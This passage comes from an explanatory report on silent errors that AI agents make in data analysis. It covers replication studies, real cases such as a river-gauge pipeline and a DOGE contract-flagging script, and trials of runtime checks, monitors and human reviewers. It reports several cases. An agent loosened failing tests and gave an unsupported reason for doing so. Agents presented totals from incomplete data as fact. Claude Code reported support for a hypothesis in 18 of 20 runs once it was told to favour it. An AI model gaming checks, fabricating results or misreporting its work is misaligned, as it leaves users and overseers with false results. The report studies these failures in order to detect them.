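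This matters for the cancer registry study, where the agent also had the published papers, including the figures it was supposed to reproduce. A second model checked the agent's method as well as its number, which should have caught simple copying. But an agent that knows the target may keep adjusting its choices until its result matches, and that could have raised the 77.4% somewhat. Kohler and colleagues hid the published results from their agents because agents in early versions of their test had often copied them.

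An office that asks an agent to recalculate last year's total faces the same problem if last year's report is in the folder.

### When repeated runs agree

Running an agent several times and comparing the answers catches mistakes that vary from run to run. In the immigration study, the sample size changed between runs, so anyone who compared two runs would have seen that the agents were making different choices somewhere.

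Repeating an analysis doesn't reveal an error when every run makes the same mistake. All six Chat and Code runs in the clinical study used the strict inequality, which would happen only once in 64 times if each run had an independent 50% chance of using it. The runs were separate sessions, but they used the same model and so shared its tendencies. One of the three Cowork runs lost the same 184 eyes, so a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number by seven to two.

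Language models can also be consistent but wrong on other kinds of task. In *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 study of three language models, repeated requests to select genes by a statistical threshold nearly always returned the same list, but some of those lists had no genes in common with the one from standard statistical software. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of its multiple-choice science questions in every configuration tested. Some of that consistency came from a preference for certain answer positions, which would not affect a data analysis.

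Agreement between runs can also depend on how finely the results are compared. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 papers three times each, and graded each table by how close its numbers were to the published ones. For more than 80% of tables, the grades stayed within one step of each other. But 25 to 32% of the pairs of individual coefficients compared between runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Two runs could therefore earn the same grade with noticeably different estimates.

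*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times with models from at least two companies. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 guessed differently about the party codes, so comparing their results would have exposed the guess. Comparison would help less with a habit that both models learned from similar code. The clinical study tested only Claude, so it cannot show whether another company's model would have kept the 184 eyes.

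### When the researchers' answer is wrong

Researchers make coding mistakes too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found such mistakes in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it assessed. So when an agent's result differs from a published one, the published result may be wrong.

In the immigration study, for example, one coefficient in the published table has two stars for statistical significance, but its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's key. An agent that calculates this cell correctly is therefore marked wrong.

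Mistakes are harder to detect when the agent repeats the researchers' own, because the agent then appears to be right. Wu and colleagues re-examined the published eye study and found that its code did not account for patients who had both eyes in the data. A person's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so treating them as unrelated usually makes results look more certain than they are. The regression method also assumes that each variable's effect stays constant over time, which was not true of several important variables.

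The agent's analyses had the same flaws. It had never seen the original script, although half of its runs followed a plan based on the published methods. It mentioned the assumption in only one run, and did not test it. When the researchers later told it to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. The agent could do the checks but rarely ran them unprompted, much like the agents that handled hazards well once a prompt had named them.

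Some questions have no single human answer to compare with the agents' results. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already tested the immigration hypothesis on the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each design and run their own analysis 20 times. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of the human teams, and most were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In 2 of its 20 runs, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

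The researchers then added an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it now reported support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs. The number of Codex runs reporting support rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's plans also more often lacked a rule for what would count as support. Comparing only its estimates with those of the human teams would have shown little difference between the two sets of runs.

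## Reports from working use

In the comparisons above, someone had a reference answer to check the agent against. People doing ordinary work rarely have one, so they find an error only when the result conflicts with something else they know or can look up.

### A quarter of the stations

The UK's Environment Agency publishes river and tide gauge measurements through an API, which lets programs request the data. In March 2026, Robin Moffatt (rmoff, 2026) described in *Claude Code isn’t going to replace data engineers (yet)* how he had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, build a pipeline for this data. The pipeline used dbt, a tool that turns raw data into connected tables and runs tests on them. Moffatt gave the agent more help than most people would, including a list of requirements and two articles he had written about the data's quirks. He also told it to fix any errors and rerun the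 build until it passed.

The finished project ran and passed its tests, but its table of stations had only 1,493 rows. The Environment Agency has about 5,458 stations, so 73% were missing.

According to Claude's explanation, which Moffatt quotes, the script had asked for up to 2,000 stations in one request. The API never returns more than 2,000 at a time and gives no warning when it leaves some out, so a script has to make further requests to get the rest. This explanation does not establish why 1,493 rows came back instead of 2,000.

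Moffatt, who reviewed the project after the build, writes that the gap becomes clear only when someone wonders why so many readings have no matching station. An analyst who used an inner join to add station locations to the readings would have lost the unmatched ones, just as the North region disappeared from the totals of the invented benefits office.

The agent's tests checked that every station had an ID and that no ID appeared twice, so they would pass with either 1,493 stations or 5,458. The agent wrote no tests of the keys in the loaded data, which Moffatt treats as a minor omission. But a test that every reading belongs to a known station would have failed immediately.

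The same script also crashed on its second run because it tried to create a table that already existed. Moffatt calls this a silly flaw that is easy to spot and fix. He was more worried by the missing stations and by the columns that the agent had silently dropped, such as each station's grid reference.

Telling an agent to continue until the tests pass also gives it a reason to loosen them. In one logged session, two tests failed because some stations had no coordinates. The agent queried the API, counted 631 such stations and turned the failures into warnings. This was reasonable, and the agent documented the change. However, it wrote that these were newly commissioned or administrative stations, although its query had only counted the blanks. An early draft of its code also set the database to skip unreadable lines in the archive, like the pandas setting described earlier.

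### Counting the government's AI tools

In February 2026, Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post used Claude Code to combine US agencies' AI inventories, in which they disclose how they use AI. The Post's analysis, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026), found 2,987 active uses at 29 agencies by the end of 2025, up 77% from 1,684 a year earlier.

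The agencies' lists are public, so anyone can repeat the count. As a rough check, the White House budget office later published a combined inventory. It contains about 3,600 uses at roughly 40 agencies, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. About 9% of those uses had ended, which leaves around 3,280.

The Post's total is about 290 lower, a difference the additional agencies could easily explain. Given this comparison, a loss on the scale of Moffatt's missing stations is very unlikely. But the comparison would not show whether a merge had dropped 100 rows, because the two counts cover different agencies at different dates.

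The word "active" is a bigger risk for someone reusing the Post's figure of 2,987, because it probably means "not retired". FedScoop reports that most of the 3,600 uses were still pilots or had not yet reached deployment, so at most about 1,500 can have been in regular operation. Anyone who took "active" to mean "in operation" would roughly double the true number.

The growth rate has a similar problem. NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had previously left out. NASA's rise accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in the official inventory. As with the change of definition in Nesta's test, readers can't tell new reporting from new use from the numbers alone.

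Following one tool from year to year is also difficult, because some agencies do not maintain the required ID for each use. An analyst then has to match tools by name and description, both of which can change. GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies when it examined inventories for 2022. Two inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

### A thousand contracts at $34 million

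The best-documented case of wrong values comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a script that used a language model to find contracts the VA could cancel. The script sent contracts to the model in fixed steps, unlike an agent. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and some of its results. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

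The script gave the model the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked for details such as the contract number and total value. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract. According to ProPublica, some values were wrong because the script supplied an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount, and others because the model picked an irrelevant number from the page.

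In these cases the wrong number was in the text, although ProPublica says the model "hallucinated" the values. A reviewer who searched the document for the number would have found it and might have accepted it. The repetition was easier to spot, since a list of the most common values would have shown $34 million about 1,100 times. The correct values were also available in a public spending database.

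The script then asked the model whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. For one contract, which covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, the model had recorded every field as "not found". It still labelled the contract munchable, reasoning that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The model had treated missing information as evidence that the service was not essential. A join can cause a similar error by turning an unmatched person into a non-recipient.

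Errors of this kind probably leaned towards cancellation. ProPublica found that the prompt's only corrections for past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he passed the list to VA employees, who later corrected the values, and that no contract ended without human review. The VA also says its staff reviewed each decision several times. The VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the DOGE list. ProPublica did not show that a wrong value caused any of these cancellations, and the model's judgements about patient care seem more likely to have influenced them.

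The public learned of the errors through a leak. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters describe receiving internal documents, the code and some results from a source. They compared the flagged contracts with public contracting websites, then talked to people who knew what the contracts were for. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate and, according to ProPublica, complained that the VA's own list of cancelled contracts was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

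### Labels on grants and job applicants

A lawsuit revealed that officials had selected humanities grants for cancellation by using ChatGPT to label projects as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). One of the labelled projects was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. In May 2026, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

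The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The judge rejected this, because officials had chosen ChatGPT for the job. Her ruling gives no error rate for the labels. The labels may not have changed many outcomes, since only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration survived.

The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* recounts an NBC News report about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Two unnamed sources told NBC that an AI tool for scanning résumés had grouped applicants without police experience with former officers. Former officers needed only four weeks of online training, so some recruits reached field offices without the required training. This is weaker evidence than the court ruling or the leaked VA code, and the tool may not have been a language model.

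### Errors without a total

These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many analyses people have run with agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives some idea of the scale of use. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, including 39% of economists and 4% of education researchers. Of the coding agent users, 97% used AI to write code for analysing quantitative data.

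Twenty percent of the sample is about 250 people. If each used an agent only twice a week, that would be about 26,000 uses a year. Not every use is a data analysis, but the published errors are a tiny fraction of what people in this sample could have checked.

The 20% is not a reliable estimate for social scientists in general. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to its own paid product, which probably attracted those already interested in AI. But the question covered only agents that run from a command line, so it missed people who used desktop apps. The survey also measured how much researchers produced without checking whether their results were right. Coding agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they may already have been more productive.

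Published errors are also a biased sample of the errors people make, because errors that leave a visible trace, such as readings without stations, are easier to find. Suppose 100 analyses each contain one error, and 10 of those errors leave a trace. If people find 5 of the 10 and only 3 of the other 90, then 5 of the 8 known errors left a trace, although only a tenth of all the errors did. Errors of meaning, such as misreading "active", are probably among the most under-reported for this reason.

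An error that someone finds must also become public to appear in reports like these. These cases became public because Moffatt was writing an article to test the agent, a source leaked the VA's code, and grant recipients sued. An office that finds a wrong total in an internal spreadsheet will usually just correct it.

Organisations may not keep their own count of errors either. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that the department's health service has no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. FedScoop reports that this limited the health service's ability to monitor errors. The finding concerns chat tools for clinical staff, but an office that used agents on payroll or benefits data without logging corrections would also find it hard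 to monitor errors.

People rarely write up analyses that worked. One exception is Reuters Institute's *From weeks of work to days*, in which a data journalist describes rebuilding two projects with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet without writing any code by hand. One used prison overcrowding figures that another journalist had collected from Italy's justice ministry. The work took days, but in 2012 it would have needed a budget and several months. This is good evidence of time saved, but not of accuracy. Organisations that rerun their own past projects, as Nesta did, can at least count both successes and failures.

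### Prototypes for federal statistics

US statistical agencies have been more cautious. They commissioned NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to build five prototype tools for preparing data, with $746,750 in funding, according to NORC. NORC's *Artificial Intelligence for Enhancing Data Quality, Standardization and Integration* (2026) describes what each does:

- one writes a first description of a file's columns
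- one sorts free text into categories
- one aligns column names and values across files
- one helps fill in missing values
- one extracts tables from documents

In slides, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics marks all of the tools as using language models except the missing-value tool. That tool flags every value it fills in, so an analyst can still tell recorded values from estimates.

The tools typically use Claude models, but only for steps that require interpreting meaning, such as deciding whether two differently named columns record the same thing. Ordinary code does the rest, and a person must approve each step that uses a language model. NORC found that the models were more accurate and consistent when given a little relevant context, such as column names and a few sample values, than when given full documentation.

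The tests used public data, including crime records from eight cities with different column names, codes and date formats. They did not cover confidential records or administrative records linked over several years. The tool for aligning files handles only single flat tables, so it would not have been used to join the benefits office's register to its payments. NORC acknowledges that public data could not fully reproduce many of the hardest problems agency staff had described in interviews.

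The final report gives no accuracy figures. NORC concludes that language models can save time on first drafts, such as a preliminary data dictionary, but that their output needs human review before it is good enough for official statistics. It expects the same to apply to agents, although it did not test any on a complete analysis. Its testers wanted to see and approve what the tools were doing, but the logs, settings and quality measures that let them do this also made the tools harder to use.

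## Trials of ways to check the output

Some agent programs already review their own work but still deliver many silent errors. DS-STAR, for example, repeatedly checks its plan against the code and results so far, and revises the plan if something looks wrong. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, including KramaBench, and audited the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of these (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a failure. In another 84, it delivered nothing.

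This September 2026 audit probably undercounts silent errors, because it leaves out wrong answers that earned partial credit, as near misses can on KramaBench.

### The RADAR runtime

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to reduce these errors. It is unrelated to the RADAR benchmark of damaged tables. RADAR is a runtime, a program that carries out an agent's data operations and can refuse them. It works in four steps:

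1. The runtime profiles every file, recording its columns, some of its values, and whether it read the whole file or only part. A language model picks the files that matter for the question, and the agent receives extracts labelled with their exact source.
2. The agent works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column, or running a query in SQL, the standard database language. Each query must name its input tables and its result. The runtime records what came out, including the columns and the number of rows.
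3. Before running a query, the runtime compares it with these records. If they conflict, it rejects the query and returns the conflicting facts with suggestions for fixing it.
4. If a filter or join runs but returns no rows, the runtime reports the values and keys involved. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides what to do.

Suppose a query keeps only rows where the country is "United States", and the agent has already listed the column's values. The runtime treats that list as complete if it has no repeats and contains as many values as there are different non-blank values in the column. That number must be above zero and no greater than a set limit. If the column holds only "USA" and "Canada", a list of those two values is complete. Because "United States" is not on the list, the runtime rejects the query and shows the agent the two values, and the agent can change its filter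 to "USA". Without this check, a count of American records would have been 0.

If the agent had seen only a preview of five Canadian rows, the runtime would not reject the query, because "United States" might appear further down.

The check does not help when clerks enter the same value in different ways, a common problem in administrative files. If some clerks typed "USA" and others typed "United States", both values are on the list, so a filter on either one passes the check but leaves out the other clerks' records.

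Another check deals with merges. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. DS-STAR merged the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, which paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same kind of merge because its records showed that both tables had several rows and the query gave no rule for pairing them. The agent then paired the entries by rank, which gives five rows.

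### Fewer bad merges, but still the wrong records

With the same language model, RADAR made 28.6% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| Runs that delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| of which wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| of which wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

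A transformation error, such as a bad merge, often conflicts with something the runtime has recorded, like the number of rows in each table, but a scope error usually conflicts only with the question. If a manager asks about North America and the agent filters on "USA", the value exists and the query returns rows, and nothing in the runtime's records shows that the manager also wanted Canada. Yan and colleagues leave interpreting the question to the language model, and scope errors made up more than half of the silent errors that remained.

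Showing the agent more of the data reduced silent errors at least as much as checking its queries did. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, feedback and automatic repairs. They rose from 289 to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made, when the researchers kept those features but gave the agent only basic file information at the start.

RADAR scored 72.3% on KramaBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 73.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 76.8% for human experts. The best system in the original 2025 tests scored 50%.

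These checks would probably not have stopped the invented benefits office's first script, which lost everyone in North. That script joined the tables on a named column that both had, and the result was not empty. In one benchmark task, DS-STAR lost a whole year of data in a similar join. RADAR's agent recovered the year only because it had inspected the data and the runtime had kept the output.

### When a tool returns part of the data

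Sometimes the data is already incomplete when it reaches the agent, as when the Environment Agency's API left out most of its stations without a warning. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) created such faults on purpose in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and assigned each run one of nine faults. Some faults returned an obvious error, such as "permission denied". The partial-data fault returned a shortened but plausible result with no error.

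The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all weaker than the best models of November 2026, when the study appeared. Claude Opus 5.5 graded their answers:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Reported a failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
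| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

"Fabricated" here means any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, even if its arithmetic was right. For example, one agent received only half of the rows, added them correctly, and reported the sum of $32,000 as total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

The 38.3% probably understates how often incomplete data led to fabricated answers. It is a share of all 324 runs assigned the partial-data fault, but the fault occurred in only 307. In 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row, which leaves 223 runs with incomplete data. If all of the roughly 124 fabricated answers came from those 223 runs, the rate was about 56%.

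In 554 of 609 runs where a request returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the request at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same damaged data, so the agent needed another source or an independent row count.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second model that watches the agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. After the first visible error, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent up to five corrections. It then checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

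1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. The code looks for the answer's main values in the output of the agent's tools and objects if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. For the remaining answers, the model checks whether the agent answered the question it was asked.

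The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated answers 6.9 points less often but was also correct 5.7 points less often. Some objections were mistaken because the code misinterpreted which calculation certain tasks required.

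Checking answers with code worked better than asking a model to judge them. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 flags it raised, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 were on correct ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where the rate of fabricated answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs it never acted, because there was no error to trigger it. Its checks on the final answer also assume that the retrieved rows are complete, so the $32,000 total would pass because it matches the sum of those rows. Telling the agents never to invent values did not help with partial data either (38% before, 40% after), although it reduced fabrication overall to 13.7%.

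### Checking the register against the payments

An office can also run simpler checks itself. Three problems in the benefits office's files could make the totals wrong: the mismatched IDs that drop North, Wei Chen's repeated payment, and the missing-value code 9999. The register's region may also show where people first signed up, while the manager wants to know which region's budget paid.

| Check | North missing | Chen counted twice | 9999 added up | Wrong kind of region |
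|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row counts and match rates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Table of every value | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reconciliation with a known total | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Planted records | If planted in the same format | If someone plants a repeat | If someone plants a code | No |
| Second analysis | If it reads the IDs differently | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Approved plan | If it says how to match IDs | If it has a rule for repeats | If it lists the codes | If it defines "region" |

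Counting rows takes one line of code before the join and another after it. Here five payments go in and three rows come out, a match rate of 60%. The rate should also be calculated for each region, using the people in the register, because an unmatched payment has no region. Neither of the two people in North matches, while both people in South do. If every record from one average-sized branch failed to match in an office with 300 branches, the overall match rate would fall by only a third of a percentage point, but a table by branch would show a match rate of zero for that branch.

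The match rate can be high even when the total is wrong. Once the IDs are fixed, all five payments match, including Chen's repeated one. False matches also raise the rate.

A frequency table shows each value in a column and how often it appears. For amounts in a large file, an analyst can instead list the most frequent values and the highest and lowest ones, which finds even a code of −1. A Harvard Physics guide to cleaning data with Claude suggests comparing every distinct value with a trusted reference and stopping at any mismatch. That would catch 9999 if the office has a list of its codes.

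This check might not catch a valid code in the wrong place. In the Next Steps survey data, Ministral wrote 1 instead of −1, and 1 was the code for the lowest income band. To find the error, the analyst would have had to compare the counts before and after cleaning and notice that the −1 group had disappeared while the lowest band had grown.

### Reconciling with a known total

Reconciliation means comparing the result with a figure from another source, such as published accounts. Suppose the accounts show that the benefits office paid out 3,950, including Anna Smith's real payment of 750. The first script's total of 12,199 is obviously wrong. Fixing the IDs raises it to 14,299, and replacing 9999 with a blank lowers it to 4,300. The remaining difference of 350 doesn't match any payment, because it is Chen's extra 1,100 minus Smith's missing 750. Once the analyst removes Chen's repeated row,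 the total is 3,200, and the remaining gap of 750 is Smith's payment.

Errors can also cancel out. If Smith's real payment had been 1,100, the accounts would show 4,300, and a script that counted Chen twice and left Smith out would match them exactly, both overall and for South.

Checking only the grand total against an outside figure would not reveal payments assigned to the wrong region, because moving money from North to South leaves the total unchanged. The outside figure may also cover different records, as with the two counts of US government AI tools. The agent should not see the outside figure, and someone else should make the comparison, because an agent given the figure may work towards it.

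### Records planted as a test

A planted record is an invented entry with a known effect on the answer. The office could add a test person in North to copies of both files, with ID 00901 in the register, ID 901 in the payments and an amount of 7. North's total should go up by 7. The first script would still return no row for North, so the test would fail and reveal the error.

If the person who adds the record types the ID as 00901 in both files, the script reports a total of 7 for North and the test passes, although Garcia and Núñez are still missing. Planted records only test for problems that someone has thought of and reproduced accurately. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, warns that results with planted errors can overstate how many natural errors a reviewer would find.

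### Approving a plan first

The Harvard Physics guide tells the agent to write a plan before running any code. The plan sorts the proposed changes into those the agent will make automatically, those it will infer and record, and those it will leave to the user. The guide also recommends making the raw files read-only and logging each change with the old value, the new value and the reason. It reports no trial of how many errors these steps catch.

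A useful plan for the benefits office has to name the columns and values: convert both ID columns to numbers, ask what 9999 means, ask whether repeated payments are real, and use the region where each person first signed up. A plan that says only "join the files on ID and add up the amounts by region" would not expose the first script's errors, because the script follows it exactly. The detailed plan lets the manager object if the region is the wrong one. Of these checks, reviewing such a plan is the most direct way to catch an error of meaning.

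The code may still depart from the plan, as it sometimes did in the eye-treatment study and in the trial of Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve. A change log helps because the reader can compare it with the plan. The log has to include deleted and unmatched rows as well as changed values. Otherwise it would omit Garcia and Núñez, whose records the script drops without changing a value.

### A second analysis by a model

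An independent analyst who reads the IDs as numbers gets 2,100 for North, and the disagreement reveals the problem. If both analysts read the IDs as text, they get the same wrong answer. Separate runs of one model can also share an error, as they did in the eye-treatment study.

Checking an output with several different models helps less than the same number of independent checks would, because models often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose shared mistakes made it equivalent to about two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 gives about two effective votes.

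Several models together can still find more problems than one model alone. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), models looked for flaws in biology data-analysis tasks that experts had already corrected. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of 24 known problems, and five models together identified 20. One flaw was a reference program that dropped some of the data although the question did not mention a filter. The RADAR runtime mostly missed similar errors. However, combining the models' findings also adds up their false alarms, so someone has to read every finding.

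*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) measured both missed defects and false alarms when checking AI-written scientific code. The researchers planted 65 defects in the code. Automatic checks caught 18, and the other 47 went to a model acting as reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 harmless changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 46 defects, bringing the total to 64 of 65, but also rejected 40 harmless changes.

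An office that used such a reviewer would spend much of its time rechecking correct work. If 10 of every 100 analyses were faulty and the same rates applied, the reviewer would reject nearly all 10 and about 52 of the 90 good ones, so only about one rejection in six would be justified.

A model can also approve wrong data and cite evidence for it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a July 2025 test in which a model checked data that people had extracted from publications, including deliberate errors. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed that two columns had been swapped, and cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries. Newer models would probably do better, but a citation alone does not show that a model has compared an entry with its source.

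A person and a model may each catch errors the other misses. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes by both. In another study it cites, agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught technical and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

### How well people find the errors

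Most organisations leave the final check to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. There is little evidence on how well this works. The five studies below, from 2025 and 2026, tested 111 people in total, and none asked them to join administrative files.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight analyses of sales data written by Llama-3.1-70B. The participants saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis, not the code. Virk and Liu warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who were best at finding them. The participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could lead to bad decisions.

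One analysis was supposed to test prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this. In a second survey with 18 new participants, eight of nine noticed a similar flaw when the explanation set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternatives to each step. A short list of steps seems to help people notice a simple omission more than extra technical detail does.

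People who can read the code also miss errors. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions. Half wrote their own queries, and the other half used a tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could check and edit. The GPT-4o group was 31% faster per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for the group that wrote their own queries. With so few people, this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table. The GPT-4o group's speed made up for its lower accuracy, so both groups produced between four and five correct answers an hour, but the GPT-4o group also produced more wrong ones.

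### Better displays and false confidence

Agents usually leave a record of their steps that a reviewer can read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary record with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent using GPT-5 had found on the web. Half the answers were wrong. Participants took nearly four minutes per answer. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display.

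The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers, since they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new display, they also rated their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted at 4.8 out of 7, rather than 3.6. In all three of the researchers' studies, people relied on whether the agent's overall process seemed reasonable, so they could miss a mistake in a single step. The manager who approves "join on ID and add up by region" could miss one in the same way.

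*MUSE* (2026) tested another option, warnings about specific steps, with 15 people who supervised agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as they built prediction models. People who saw only the raw log completed half of their tasks, in an average of 26 minutes. Those who saw summaries and warnings completed 90%, in 17 to 19 minutes. All seven failed tasks reached the 30-minute limit, so these figures mostly show that people worked faster, not that they caught more wrong results.

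How participants responded to the warnings is more relevant to administrative data. Of the warnings, 56% were about the agent assuming what a column meant without checking, and 16% were about it not looking at missing data. With the MUSE display, participants asked for a fix seven times after a warning that the agent had tested its model on only one split of the data, but only twice after a warning about the meaning of the data. Testing on a single split has a standard solution, but resolving a warning about meaning requires someone to find out what the column means, and most participants did not act on those warnings.

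### Running a check is not enough

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. In this October 2026 experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills asked a coding agent to write short functions. Some functions contained a planted error that the automatic tests did not catch, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic requirements.

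Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate rose with Python experience, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, but did not rise with experience of AI agents.

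One task resembled the payments file. The function had to add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the failures. In 23 cases the checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant. Similarly, printing a match rate of 60% would help the benefits office only if someone then looked into which 40% were missing.

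Participants' results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive at best.

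Checks of human-written work can also give poor results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors in a paper.

A reviewer's expectations may matter as much as their skill. *Counting the Bandages* tested the effect of expectations with simulated reviewers who checked drafts before the drafts went to a client. When told the true error rate, which was 30%, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.
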